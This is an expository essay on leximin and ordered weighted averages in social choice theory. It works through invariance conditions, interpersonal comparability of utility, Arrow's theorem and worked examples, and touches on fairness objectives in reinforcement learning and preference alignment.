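# Interpersonal Comparability and Utility Normalisation for Leximin and Ordered Weighted Averages

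## Leximin, ordered weighted averages and the comparisons they presuppose

Leximin and the ordered weighted average (OWA) are rules for ranking outcomes that affect several people. Both favour the people who fare worst. Leximin gives them absolute priority, while an OWA gives them heavier weights. Economists and philosophers defend such rules as alternatives to adding up everybody's welfare, and engineers now build them into software that serves many users. Each rule takes a number for each person's utility and first sorts these numbers from lowest to highest. Sorting them presupposes a common scale for comparing one person's utility with another's.

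The difficulty arises even for a heating controller in a shared flat. Two tenants, Mira and Tom, have each rated two settings out of ten. Mira gives 18 degrees a 4 and 22 degrees a 6. Tom gives 18 degrees a 10 and 22 degrees a 7. The landlord has told the controller to protect whoever is worse off. By these ratings, Mira is worse off at both settings, and she prefers 22 degrees, so the controller chooses 22.

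Now suppose that Tom rates any given level of comfort four points higher than Mira would. On Mira's scale, his ratings are 6 at 18 degrees and 3 at 22 degrees. The lowest rating at 18 degrees is still Mira's 4, but at 22 degrees it is Tom's 3, so the controller should choose 18. Tom's and Mira's preferences are the same in both versions, so something else must determine which of them is worse off.

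### What a utility function records

A person's utility function represents their preference ordering by assigning a number u(x) to every outcome x so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the person likes x at least as much as y. If Mira prefers 22 degrees to 20 and 20 to 18, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 for 18, 20 and 22 degrees represent her ordering, and so do 0, 1 and 100. In general, if u represents a preference ordering, so does f(u) for any strictly increasing function f. Utility is called ordinal when its numbers convey only the ordering.

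Preferences over lotteries, meaning gambles with known chances, carry more. If Mira's choices among gambles satisfy the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, some utility function has an expected value that ranks the gambles as she does. Say she is indifferent between 20 degrees for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of 22 degrees and a 30 per cent chance of 18. Then

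u(20) = 0.7 · u(22) + 0.3 · u(18).

If 18 degrees has utility 0 and 22 degrees has utility 10, then 20 degrees must have utility 7. If the end points are 4 and 6 instead, it must have utility 5.4. In both cases 20 degrees lies seven tenths of the way up. Mira's choices determine this fraction but not the utilities of the two end points. So u and αu + β represent the same preferences for any positive α and any β. Replacing u with αu + β is called a positive affine transformation, and utility that is fixed only up to such transformations is called cardinal. Changing β moves the zero, and changing α changes the unit. The zero and the unit are the two conventions needed to express Mira's level, meaning how well off she is in an outcome, as a number.

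In *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, Endriss (2010) gives chocolate, strawberries and potatoes utilities of 20, 8 and 2, and doubts whether it is reasonable to say that the preference for chocolate over potatoes is 2.5 times as intense as the preference for strawberries over potatoes. The doubt is fair, and the figure of 2.5 is also a problem because it is the ratio of the raw utilities, 20 to 8, which changes if the zero moves. The ratio of the differences in utility from potatoes, 18 to 6, is 3, and it stays the same under any change of zero or unit.

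Endriss adds that it may not be reasonable either to say that one person appreciates chocolate more than another appreciates pumpkin pie. Lotteries can't settle such comparisons, because Mira's α and β are chosen separately from Tom's, and no gamble that either of them accepts or rejects links the two choices. Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 impossibility theorem shaped modern social choice theory, concluded that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* contrasts this with Amartya Sen's view that a planner who ranks social alternatives may need comparable measurements of welfare, or information about what people are able to do and be.

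### Four rules on one table

To define the rules, we assume for now that this problem is solved, so that equal numbers mean equal utility levels for everyone. Let n people have utilities u₁(x), …, uₙ(x) in outcome x, and let r₁(x) ≤ … ≤ rₙ(x) be the same numbers in ascending order. Then r₁(x) is the utility level of the worst-off person in x, whoever that is.

- The sum rule prefers x to y when u₁(x) + … + uₙ(x) is greater than u₁(y) + … + uₙ(y).
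- Maximin prefers x to y when r₁(x) > r₁(y).
- Leximin prefers x to y when there is a rank k at which rₖ(x) > rₖ(y), while rⱼ(x) = rⱼ(y) at every lower rank j.
- An OWA prefers x to y when w₁r₁(x) + … + wₙrₙ(x) is greater than the same expression for y. The weights sum to one, are never negative, never rise with rank (w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ) and are not all equal.

Adding a third tenant, Lena, shows the differences. The table gives each tenant's level under four heating schedules, then the result of applying each rule to those levels.

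| Schedule | Mira | Tom | Lena | Sorted | Sum | OWA with weights 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | OWA with weights 25/31, 5/31, 1/31 | Lowest level (maximin) | Place under leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 15 | 7 | 1, 7, 15 | 23 | 4.71 | 2.42 | 1 | 4 |
| Q | 8 | 3 | 10 | 3, 8, 10 | 21 | 5.43 | 4.03 | 3 | 3 |
| R | 4 | 9 | 4 | 4, 4, 9 | 17 | 4.71 | 4.16 | 4 | 2 |
| S | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 15 | 4.57 | 4.23 | 4 | 1 |

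The sum rule picks P and leaves Mira at 1. The OWA with the gentler weights picks Q. Maximin ranks R and S equally because the lowest level is 4 in both. Leximin then compares the second-lowest levels, which are 4 in R and 5 in S, and picks S.

Mira and Lena are worst off under schedule R and Tom is worst off under S, so the comparison at the lowest rank is between Tom's level under S and Mira's under R. Nebel and Stefánsson, in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution*, describe leximin as choosing the distribution that is better for "the worst-off person whose welfare differs". This description fits the formal rule only if "person" means a position in the sorted list, because leximin does not follow a named individual from one outcome to the next.

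Both OWA columns use a family of weights from Endriss's notes. Rank k gets the weight αᵏ⁻¹, divided here by the total so that the weights sum to one. The first OWA column has α = 1/2 and the second has α = 1/5. With α = 1 the weights are equal and the ranking is that of the sum rule, which is why the definition above excludes this case. With α = 0 the lowest rank gets all the weight, which gives maximin, and R and S tie again. As α approaches 0 but stays positive, the ranking approaches leximin, because the second rank keeps a small weight that can break ties. For these four schedules, the OWA ranking matches leximin for all positive α below about 0.24.

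No single α achieves this for every set of options. At α = 1/5, a fifth schedule with levels of 3, 20 and 20 would score 6.29 and beat S, but leximin would rank it below both R and S. Endriss cites a proof by Hervé Moulin that no numerical function represents leximin over all possible utilities, so an OWA can only approximate it.

The literature does not fully agree on what the approximation requires. Nguyen and Weng (2018), in *An Efficient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Fair Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, say that leximin results when the differences between the weights tend to infinity, but their weights lie between 0 and 1, so the differences cannot do so. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, instead require the ratio of each weight to the next to tend to infinity, and that is the version to use.

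### How much priority, and where the rules come from

Critics of the sum rule object that it ignores distribution. In Endriss's example, it ranks utilities of 101 and 0 above 50 and 50. Leximin is criticised for giving too much priority to the worst off. Nguyen and Weng point out that it prefers a society where everybody has 1 to one where one person has 0 and all the others have 100. Nebel and Stefánsson report that most contemporary theorists of distribution find leximin implausibly extreme for this kind of reason, since an arbitrarily small benefit to the very worst off outweighs any benefit to any number of people who are slightly better off and may still be doing badly.

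An OWA with strictly falling, positive weights sits between the two. It always rewards a transfer of utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one if the transfer is smaller than the gap between them (the Pigou–Dalton principle), but it also lets a large enough gain higher up outweigh a small loss at the bottom. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends such a rule, which she calls rank-weighted utilitarianism. *Relative priority* (Buchak 2022) gives an example in which Ann has 200, Bob 100 and Cecil 300, and the alternative is 200 for each. The sums are equal, but with weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, from worst-off to best-off, the unequal distribution scores about 156 and the equal one 200. These are the weights of the ordinary Gini index, the economists' standard measure of inequality, for three people. Buchak assumes that utility is given, whether it "tracks some objective fact or is derived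 from preferences". That is reasonable for her purpose, but somebody else then has to supply utilities on a scale common to all three people.

Leximin goes back to John Rawls, whose difference principle of 1971 permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. Rawls measured advantage by an index of primary goods, such as income and opportunities, so he did not need to compare utilities. Sen and other economists applied the idea to welfare, with the lexicographic clause for ties. Sen's *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* derives the rule from axioms. Peter Hammond had reached similar results shortly before, as had Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers in joint work.

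The OWA formula has separate origins in economics and engineering. In economics it comes from *Generalized gini inequality indices* (Weymark, 1981), which is why many papers call an OWA with falling weights a generalised Gini welfare function. In engineering it comes from *On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking* (Yager, 1988), which uses it to combine several criteria into one decision. The result lies between requiring an option to satisfy all the criteria and requiring it to satisfy at least one. The sorting order can differ between the two literatures. Yager's definition, as reproduced in *Ordered Weighted Averaging Operators 1988–2014* (Emrouznejad and Marra, 2014), puts the largest value first, so weights that protect the worst off when the smallest value comes first favour the best off under his definition.

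Both settings start with a common scale, since incomes are all measured in money and Yager's criteria all take values between 0 and 1. The same formula can be applied to people's utilities, but these don't automatically share a scale.

### What AI systems sort

AI researchers use these rules when one system has several beneficiaries. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, the reward may be a list with one entry per user. Maximising a weighted sum of the entries can sacrifice some users to overall efficiency, while maximin often gives up large gains to everyone but the worst-off. Siddique and colleagues adopt generalised Gini welfare to avoid both problems, and *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives much the same reason for using it. *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings* (Do and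 Usunier, 2022) applies the function to recommendations of films and music, where extra weight on the lowest utilities can benefit, for example, the worst-off tenth of users.

Work on language models has moved in a similar direction. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) describes Group Robust Preference Optimization, a training method that minimises the largest training loss of any group of users. This is maximin with losses in place of utilities. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies whose preferences to collect when feedback is scarce, using a family of welfare objectives with the max–min allocation at one extreme. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), however, defines the welfare of a deployed model as a weighted sum of individual welfares.

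One of the test environments of Siddique and colleagues simulates the conservation of sea otters and of the northern abalone, which the otters eat. The reward consists of the population densities of the two species, so the rule sorts these densities and treats the species with the lower one as worse off. An ecologist would have to judge whether a density of 0.4 is worse for otters than 0.5 is for abalones, and the formula has no term for that judgement. In another environment, an agent gathers gold, gems and stones, and the designers make the exchange rate explicit by valuing a piece of gold or a gem at 1 and a stone at 0.4.

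Do and Usunier take as given a number between 0 and 1 for each user and item, for example the probability that the user will like the item. A user with low predicted probabilities across the whole catalogue then counts as badly off. The recommendations may serve that user poorly, but the user may also be hard to please, or the model may have too little data for a confident prediction. *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from several teachers' preferences, halves the weight from each rank to the next, as in the first OWA column above. It uses the resulting score only as a diagnostic and leaves open the normative question of how to treat the worst-off teacher.

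A different way of writing the OWA brings out what is at stake. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines it as a minimum: hand out the weights to named people in every possible order, compute each weighted sum, and keep the smallest. The smallest sum is the one in which the heaviest weight falls on the lowest utility. For Mira and Tom, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the OWA is therefore the smaller of

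0.7 · Mira + 0.3 · Tom and 0.3 · Mira + 0.7 · Tom.

On the raw ratings, the OWA is 5.8 for 18 degrees and 6.3 for 22, with the heavy weight on Mira's rating at both settings. Subtracting four points from Tom's ratings changes the scores to 4.6 and 3.9. The heavy weight at 22 degrees is now on Tom's rating, and the choice changes to 18. The sum rule ranks 18 degrees higher both before the correction (14 to 13) and after it (10 to 9), because the correction lowers both sums by four.

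A rank-based rule first sorts people by level, so a mistake about Tom's level can change whose interests get priority. Rules differ in how much of a common scale they require people to share. The landlord's instruction to protect the worse off assumes that Tom's 7 and Mira's 6 are already on the same scale. This raises the question of what could justify that assumption, or the four-point correction, when only each person's preferences have been observed.

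## How invariance conditions state what utility numbers mean

In 1970, Sen provided a precise way to state the claim that Tom's 7 and Mira's 6 lie on one scale. He let the social ranking depend on everybody's utility numbers and then specified which changes to the numbers must leave the ranking unchanged. The more of these changes there are, the less information the numbers carry.

### From a profile to a ranking

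The main example from here on has two people, Ana and Ben, and five options. Each person's utilities are on a separate arbitrary scale, so the last two columns, which combine the two people's utilities, don't yet mean anything.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| b | 6 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| c | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| d | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| e | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

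Ana's and Ben's utilities form a profile, which is a list of utility functions over the same options, one for each person. A social welfare functional is a rule that takes any profile and returns a ranking of the options. For this profile, the sum rule ranks c first, then b, then a, d and e tied. Leximin gives the same ranking with b and c swapped.

Because a functional must rank the options for every possible profile, economists can impose conditions that link these rankings. Pareto indifference requires a tie between two options whenever each person is equally well off in both, as with d and e. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the ranking of two options to depend only on people's utilities for those two. A functional that covers all profiles and meets both conditions amounts to one fixed ranking of lists of utilities. If it places (8, 4) above (6, 5) once, it always does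 so, whichever options have these utilities and whatever other options are available. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, credit this result to Sen and Hammond and call it the traditional formulation of welfarism, the doctrine that only people's well-being matters to the ranking.

An invariance condition specifies a class of admissible transformations. If an admissible transformation turns one profile into another, the two profiles carry the same information, and the functional must rank the options the same way for both. A statement about utilities is meaningful when no admissible transformation can change whether it is true.

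### Seven classes of transformation

In the table below, u is any person's utility, φ is a strictly increasing function, and every α is positive. A subscript i means that each person may have a different function or constant. The right-hand column shows what the numbers in the example would mean if they belonged to each class.

| Class | Admissible change | A meaningful statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal non-comparability | φᵢ(u) | Ana is better off in c than in b. |
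| Cardinal non-comparability | αᵢu + βᵢ | Ana gains three times as much from a to b as from b to c. |
| Ordinal level comparability | φ(u) | In b, Ana is better off than Ben. |
| Cardinal unit comparability | αu + βᵢ | From b to c, Ana gains twice what Ben loses. |
| Cardinal full comparability | αu + β | The gap between Ana and Ben is four times as large in c as in b. |
| Ratio scale, non-comparable | αᵢu | Ana is a third better off in c than in b. |
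| Ratio scale, fully comparable | αu | In c, Ana is twice as well off as Ben. |

Ana's and Ben's scales are arbitrary and separate, so only the statements for ordinal and cardinal non-comparability are true of them. The other statements require a further assumption.

The classes nest in part. Writing ⊂ for "is contained in", we have

αu ⊂ αu + β ⊂ αu + βᵢ ⊂ αᵢu + βᵢ ⊂ φᵢ(u),

αu + β ⊂ φ(u) ⊂ φᵢ(u),

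αu ⊂ αᵢu ⊂ αᵢu + βᵢ.

A functional that is invariant under a class of transformations is also invariant under every subclass, but not necessarily under a larger class. Allowing more transformations therefore leaves fewer meaningful statements and fewer rules to choose from. Ordinal non-comparability is the most restrictive condition because its class of transformations contains all the others.

Leximin requires ordinal level comparability, while the sum rule requires cardinal unit comparability, and neither implies the other. The next table shows four changes to the example.

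| Change | Ana | Ben | First by sum | First by leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 6, 8, 10, 10 | 10, 5, 4, 0, 0 | c | b |
| Double both and add 1 | 1, 13, 17, 21, 21 | 21, 11, 9, 1, 1 | c | b |
| Square both | 0, 36, 64, 100, 100 | 100, 25, 16, 0, 0 | a, d and e | b |
| Add 5 to Ben's | 0, 6, 8, 10, 10 | 15, 10, 9, 5, 5 | c | c |
| Triple Ben's | 0, 6, 8, 10, 10 | 30, 15, 12, 0, 0 | a | c |

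Squaring everyone's utilities applies the same increasing transformation to each person, because none of the utilities is negative. It doesn't change leximin's choice, which depends only on which numbers are larger, but it can change which sum is largest. Adding 5 to Ben's utilities works like the four-point correction to Tom's ratings. The sum rule still picks c, but leximin switches from b to c because Ana is now the worse-off person in both options. Tripling Ben's utilities changes both rules' choices. An OWA sorts utilities and adds them, so it needs both levels and differences to be comparable between people.

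Adding utilities requires more than knowing which of two gains is larger. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, give the levels 1, 2 and 4 as an example. Replacing the 4 with a 5 keeps all the differences in the same order. But suppose one person rises from the middle level to the top while two people fall from the middle to the bottom. With a top level of 4, the gain of 2 balances the two losses of 1. With a top level of 5, the gain is 3 and outweighs them. The sum rule relies on the ratios of differences, which a common unit preserves.

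Ratio scales need a fixed zero. d'Aspremont and Gevers confine these scales to utilities that all have the same sign, as when zero stands for a worst conceivable outcome. People cannot share a movable zero while keeping separate units. The admissible change would be αᵢu + β, and undoing it gives u/αᵢ − β/αᵢ, which shifts the zero by a different amount for each person. One profile could then be equivalent to another without the reverse being true. d'Aspremont and Gevers credit this point to the economist Avinash Dixit.

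### Why cardinal utility alone does not escape Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns ordinal non-comparability. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, restates it for social welfare functionals. With at least three options and at least two people, no functional that ranks the options for every profile can satisfy all of these conditions:

- Weak Pareto: if everybody is better off in x than in y, x ranks above y.
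- Independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences always determine the ranking.
- Ordinal non-comparability.

Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when cardinal non-comparability replaces ordinal non-comparability. Collecting richer information about each person, for instance from choices among lotteries, can replace ordinal utility with cardinal utility, but this alone doesn't avoid the impossibility.

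For two people, the fixed ranking of utility pairs makes the reason easy to see. Compare b, with utilities (6, 5), and c, with utilities (8, 4). Ana prefers c and Ben prefers b. Now stretch each person's scale around their utility for b:

Ana: u becomes 6 + k(u − 6), Ben: u becomes 5 + m(u − 5), with k and m positive.

Both changes are positive affine transformations, so they are admissible. Option b stays at (6, 5), while c moves to (6 + 2k, 5 − m). By choosing k and m, we can move c to any pair where Ana has more than 6 and Ben has less than 5. The functional must therefore rank c against b the same way for all these pairs as it does when c is at (8, 4).

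That verdict can't be a tie. If it were, (8, 4) and (9, 4.5) would both tie with (6, 5) and so with each other, although both people are better off with (9, 4.5). So the functional must rank either b or c higher. Suppose it ranks c higher, as Ana does. Then any gain for Ana outweighs any loss for Ben, whatever their sizes. Shifting the two zeros moves the starting point from (6, 5) to any other pair, so the functional follows Ana's preference whenever the two disagree. When they agree, weak Pareto makes it follow their shared preference. Ana is therefore a dictator. If the functional had ranked b higher, Ben would be. With more people, the proof takes more steps.

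Cardinal utility adds to an ordering the ratios between utility differences, which require at least three options. For example, Ana's utility for b may lie three quarters of the way from her utility for a to her utility for c, but independence forbids using a to rank b against c. That leaves two numbers per person, and a positive affine transformation, with its two free constants, can turn them into any other two numbers in the same order. The ranking of b against c can therefore use only each person's ordering of the two, so cardinality alone, as Sen observed, does not seem to help.

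A ratio scale has only one free constant, the unit, and this changes the result. Ana's 8 is four thirds of her 6 in any unit. If all utilities are positive, a functional can rank options by the product of people's utilities, which is 30 for b and 32 for c. Tripling Ben's utilities makes the products 90 and 96, so c still ranks higher. Baccelli points out that such a functional satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions even though each person has a separate unit. Ratio scales with separate units don't help a rank-based rule, however, because there is still no fact about whether Ana or Ben is worse off.

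The more familiar way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to make utilities comparable between people. Maximin meets Arrow's other conditions under ordinal level comparability, and the sum rule meets them under cardinal unit comparability.

### One ranking of positions

Level comparability has a plain reading that needs no numbers. Take every pair of an option and a person and treat it as a position that somebody could occupy, such as being Ana in option b or being Ben in option c. Sen's extended ordering is a single ranking of all these positions from best to worst. If we take the numbers in the example at face value, it runs as follows:

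1. Ana in d, Ana in e and Ben in a
2. Ana in c
3. Ana in b
4. Ben in b
5. Ben in c
6. Ana in a, Ben in d and Ben in e

This extended ordering is enough to apply leximin. Ben has the worst position in both b and c, and he is better off in b, so leximin ranks b above c. Any two profiles that produce the same extended ordering differ only by a common increasing transformation, so ordinal level comparability treats them as equivalent.

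Ana's preferences determine the order of her five positions and Ben's determine the order of his, but together they don't determine how the two lists merge into one. d'Aspremont and Gevers give a formula for how much is missing. With two people, five options and no ties, there are 5! × 5! = 14,400 possible pairs of individual orderings and 10! = 3,628,800 orderings of all ten positions, called extended orderings. Each pair of individual orderings is therefore compatible with 252 extended orderings. Adding 5 to Ben's utilities, as in the earlier table, changes how the two lists interleave.

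In d'Aspremont and Gevers's account, an ethical observer chooses among the interleavings by making what Arrow called judgements of extended sympathy, such as that it would be better to be myself in this state than to be you in that one. To judge what it is like to be Ben in c, the observer must take on Ben's characteristics as well as his circumstances. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended the sum rule, suggested that people would share one fundamental preference over such positions once they set aside their personal traits. d'Aspremont and Gevers leave open whether this would prevent serious disagreement between observers. The formalism takes the extended ordering as an input, so it doesn't depend on the answer.

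### A new unit or a new level of welfare

Sen noticed a problem with invariance conditions. If everybody's utility number doubles, everybody may be twice as well off, or the unit of measurement may have been halved. A change of unit should not affect the social ranking, but a real change in welfare might. The invariance condition applies to both cases because the functional's only inputs are the utility numbers.

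Morreau and Weymark construct a rule for which the difference matters. It sets a minimum acceptable level of welfare. If everybody reaches the minimum in both options, the rule compares total welfare. Otherwise, it compares the lowest levels. They suggest applying the rule to life expectancy, with the unit changed from a year to half a year.

| Situation | Levels in x | Levels in y | Minimum | Better option |
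|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original welfare, in years | 40, 70 | 50, 50 | 25 | x, by sum |
| Half the welfare, in years | 20, 35 | 25, 25 | 25 | y, by lowest level |
| Half the welfare, in half-years | 40, 70 | 50, 50 | 50 | y, by lowest level |

The original situation and the one in half-years have the same utility numbers, but the rule ranks the options differently in each. The traditional independence condition prohibits this, so it excludes a rule that many people would find reasonable.

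Morreau and Weymark solve this by giving the functional the measurement scales as well as the numbers. A scale includes an interpretation that fixes what each number means. Pareto indifference and independence then apply only between profiles on the same scales, and invariance applies only when numbers and scales change together. Invariance is then much weaker, because it determines how a social ranking translates from years into half-years but lets any ranking that meets the other conditions serve as the starting point. Dictatorship no longer follows even when utilities are ordinal and non-comparable, because the interpretation of the scales supplies information that the individual preferences lack.

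For rank-based rules, this shifts the problem to how we interpret the scales. We could apply leximin to Mira's and Tom's original ratings, or first lower Tom's ratings by four points and then apply it. Both rankings satisfy invariance in Morreau and Weymark's framework, provided that we translate them correctly whenever the scales change, but they still differ on the heating. To choose between them, we need an interpretation on which a 4 from Mira and a 4 from Tom mean the same level of comfort, and the framework assumes that the scales come with one.

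*Ethics without numbers* (Nebel 2023) goes further by defining functionals on welfare levels themselves instead of numbers, just as a physical law concerns masses rather than the figures on a particular scale. If levels are comparable between people, they all belong to one ordered set; otherwise each person has a separate set. Because this framework has no units to change, a transformation always represents a real change in somebody's welfare, and the arbitrariness of units gives no reason to ignore it.

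One of Nebel's examples is a rule called Headcount-then-Leximin, which ranks an option higher if it has more people above a special level and uses leximin to break ties. Suppose that Ana's and Ben's levels are comparable and that the special level is 7. Nobody is above 7 in b, but one person is above it in each of the other four options, so leximin selects c from those four. If Ana's level in b rises from 6 to 7.5, the extended ordering of the ten positions stays the same, but all five options now have one person above 7, and leximin selects b.

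The rule therefore violates the invariance condition for ordinal level comparability, although it does not depend on how much better off one person is than another. Nebel argues that a rule can single out a level using only ordinal information. For example, the Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness and has no meaningful unit, and a collector who accepts only rocks above a certain Mohs level is still treating the scale as ordinal. The special level comes from the collector's policy, or in the case of welfare from the moral rule.

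The same objection to invariance arises with richer information. Kolm–Pollak prioritarianism, a rule that gives more weight to people at lower levels without ranking them, sums −exp(−v/λ) over everybody, where v is a person's level and λ is a fixed level of welfare. If everybody is at λ, the average score is −0.368. If half the people are at λ/2 and half at 2λ, it is −0.371, so the equal distribution is better. Halving everybody's welfare changes the scores to −0.607 and −0.573, so the unequal distribution is better. Ratio-scale invariance rules out this reversal, but Nebel sees no reason why a real fall in everyone's welfare should leave the ranking unchanged.

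Nebel's argument weakens any defence of leximin that relies on invariance to rule out its competitors, as a 1977 theorem by d'Aspremont and Gevers does. He grants that, other things being equal, a theory that satisfies the general principle behind these conditions is preferable to one that violates it. He also describes a functional that avoids dictatorship without comparing people, by counting how many are above a special level of their own. Leximin still needs to compare levels between people, because if Ana's levels and Ben's belong to separate sets, neither person is worse off than the other and leximin cannot put their levels in order.

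### Whether every rule compares people somehow

Most social choice theorists now reject Arrow and Sen's view that the impossibility theorem shows acceptable social choice requires interpersonal comparisons of welfare, because some functionals keep non-comparability and give up independence instead. For example, the Borda count gives each option a point for every option that a person ranks below it, then adds up the points across people. Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds the rescaled utilities. Changing the zero or unit of one person's utility scale affects neither result.

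Baccelli argues that both rules still compare people. Ana's utility in b is 0.6 of the way from her worst option to her best, and Ben's is 0.5 of the way. The rescalings that cardinal non-comparability allows don't change these fractions, so it is meaningful to say that 0.6 exceeds 0.5 even under that condition. Baccelli counts this as a comparison of welfare information, though an unfamiliar kind. The Borda count compares how many options each person ranks below a given one, which he classes as another sort of personal data. Giving up independence helps because it lets a rule use the other options to make such comparisons. His revised claim is that a functional that satisfies weak Pareto and has no dictator must compare either people's welfare or some other information about them.

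Fleurbaey and Hammond had already considered a similar claim and doubted that it was very profound, since even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli replies that the revised claim identifies what the escapes from Arrow's theorem have in common. That seems right as an account of the theory, but it does little to help anyone choose a rule, and Baccelli explicitly leaves open whether ranks or rescaled utilities are an appropriate ethical basis for social choice.

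A rank-based rule can use these substitutes too. Replacing the sum in relative utilitarianism with the minimum gives what Baccelli calls relative egalitarianism, which favours the person who is the smallest fraction of the way up their own scale. One can do the same with Borda points. A rank-based rule can therefore always order people by some number, even when nobody has established whose welfare is lower.

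Borda points can give strange results, as a variation on an example from d'Aspremont and Gevers shows. Three selfish people are to share a cake. The first gets 0, 1 or 2 per cent of it, and the other two split the rest equally. The Borda points for the three options are 0, 1 and 2 for the first person, and 2, 1 and 0 for each of the others. Adding the points favours giving the first person nothing, which is why d'Aspremont and Gevers reject the Borda count as a way of judging outcomes. Applying leximin to the points favours 1 per cent. It rejects 2 per cent because the other two people would then have 0 points each and so count as the worst off, even though each would get 49 per cent of the cake.

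## What leximin needs and what ordered weighted averages need

Suppose two people have utility levels of 1 and 5 in outcome x, and of 2 and 3 in outcome y, on a common scale. Leximin ranks y above x because the lowest level rises from 1 to 2. An ordered weighted average with weights of 0.6 on the lower level and 0.4 on the higher ranks x above y, by 2.6 to 2.4. The rules differ in how much the better-off person's loss counts, and they also need different information about the scale.

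### Stretching a common scale

Applying the same strictly increasing function φ to everybody's utilities does not change how leximin ranks any two outcomes x and y. Within each outcome, φ preserves the order of people's utilities, so the sorted levels r₁(x), …, rₙ(x) become φ(r₁(x)), …, φ(rₙ(x)). Because φ also keeps equal levels equal and larger levels larger, x and y still first differ at the same rank, and the same outcome has the higher level there.

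This proof fails if each person may have a separate function, even one that only moves the zero. Subtracting 4 from the second person's utilities changes x to (1, 1) and y to (2, −1). Leximin now ranks x above y, although the second person still prefers x to y and loses the same 2 units from x to y.

For an OWA, let everybody's utility change from u to αu + β, with α positive. The order again stays the same, and because the weights sum to one,

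w₁(αr₁ + β) + … + wₙ(αrₙ + β) = α(w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ) + β.

Every outcome's score changes in the same way, so the ranking doesn't change. A nonlinear function doesn't factor out like this, as the square roots in the table show.

| Change | x | y | OWA of x | OWA of y | OWA prefers | Leximin prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 5 | 2, 3 | 2.60 | 2.40 | x | y |
| Multiply all by 10 and add 3 | 13, 53 | 23, 33 | 29.00 | 27.00 | x | y |
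| Take square roots | 1, 2.24 | 1.41, 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.54 | y | y |
| Subtract 4 from the second person | 1, 1 | 2, −1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | x | x |

From x to y, the worse-off person gains 1 and the better-off person loses 2. The weights make a unit at the bottom worth 1.5 units at the top, so the loss outweighs the gain and the OWA prefers x. After square roots, the gain is 0.41 and the loss is 0.50, only 1.22 times the gain, so the OWA prefers y. An OWA therefore needs the ratio of one person's loss to another's gain. It also needs levels to determine who gets the heavier weight. Moving one person's zero happens not to change the OWA's choice in the last row, but it did change the choice when the landlord's controller subtracted four points from Tom's ratings.

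The difference matters for data that carry little information beyond order. Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes (2017), in *Hammond’s Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities*, mention health and happiness reported in questionnaires, and cognitive ability measured by test scores. If a questionnaire offers five grades of happiness that mean the same to everyone, leximin gives the same ranking whether an analyst codes them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, but an OWA's ranking may change with the coding.

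Even with a common zero and unit, a rule is limited in what it can express. In *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, Roberts (2006) supposes that levels of 8 and 14 are as good as 10 and 10. Rescaling around 10 turns the first pair into 9 and 12, or into 6 and 18, so these must also be as good as 10 and 10. An OWA with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 scores all four pairs at 10. No rule that relies only on a common zero and unit can express the view that the badness of a gap grows faster than its size. Roberts thinks that expressing this view would require an independent yardstick of welfare.

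### Axioms that single out leximin

Hammond's 1976 characterisation uses no invariance condition. Its central axiom, now known as Hammond equity, covers two people whose interests conflict while everyone else is as well off in one outcome as in the other. If one of the two is worse off than the other in both outcomes, the outcome that person prefers is better. The sizes of the gain and the loss are irrelevant, so the axiom ranks y above x in the example above. The Pigou–Dalton principle does not apply there, because it covers only transfers in which one person gains what the other loses. Gravel and colleagues point out that a common nonlinear change of scale may make the gain and the loss unequal, but the two people will still have moved closer together.

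d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, restate the result with a somewhat stronger equity axiom than Hammond's. Leximin is the only social welfare functional that satisfies it together with independence of irrelevant alternatives, anonymity and strong Pareto. Anonymity means that swapping people's utility functions leaves the ranking unchanged. Strong Pareto means that x is better than y if nobody is worse off in x and somebody is better off.

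Hammond equity mentions only two people at a time, which makes it look milder than it is. Take three people at 0, 100 and 100, and compare this with everybody at 1, much as Nguyen and Weng did to show how extreme leximin is. Each step below is an improvement:

(0, 100, 100) → (0.3, 0.7, 100) → (0.6, 0.7, 0.9) → (1, 1, 1).

The first two steps each raise the worst-off person slightly and lower one better-off person without reversing their order, so both steps are acceptable under Hammond equity. The third is acceptable under strong Pareto. Anyone who accepts both axioms must therefore accept that one person's gain of 1 outweighs losses of 99 each for two others, and the same argument works for any number of losers.

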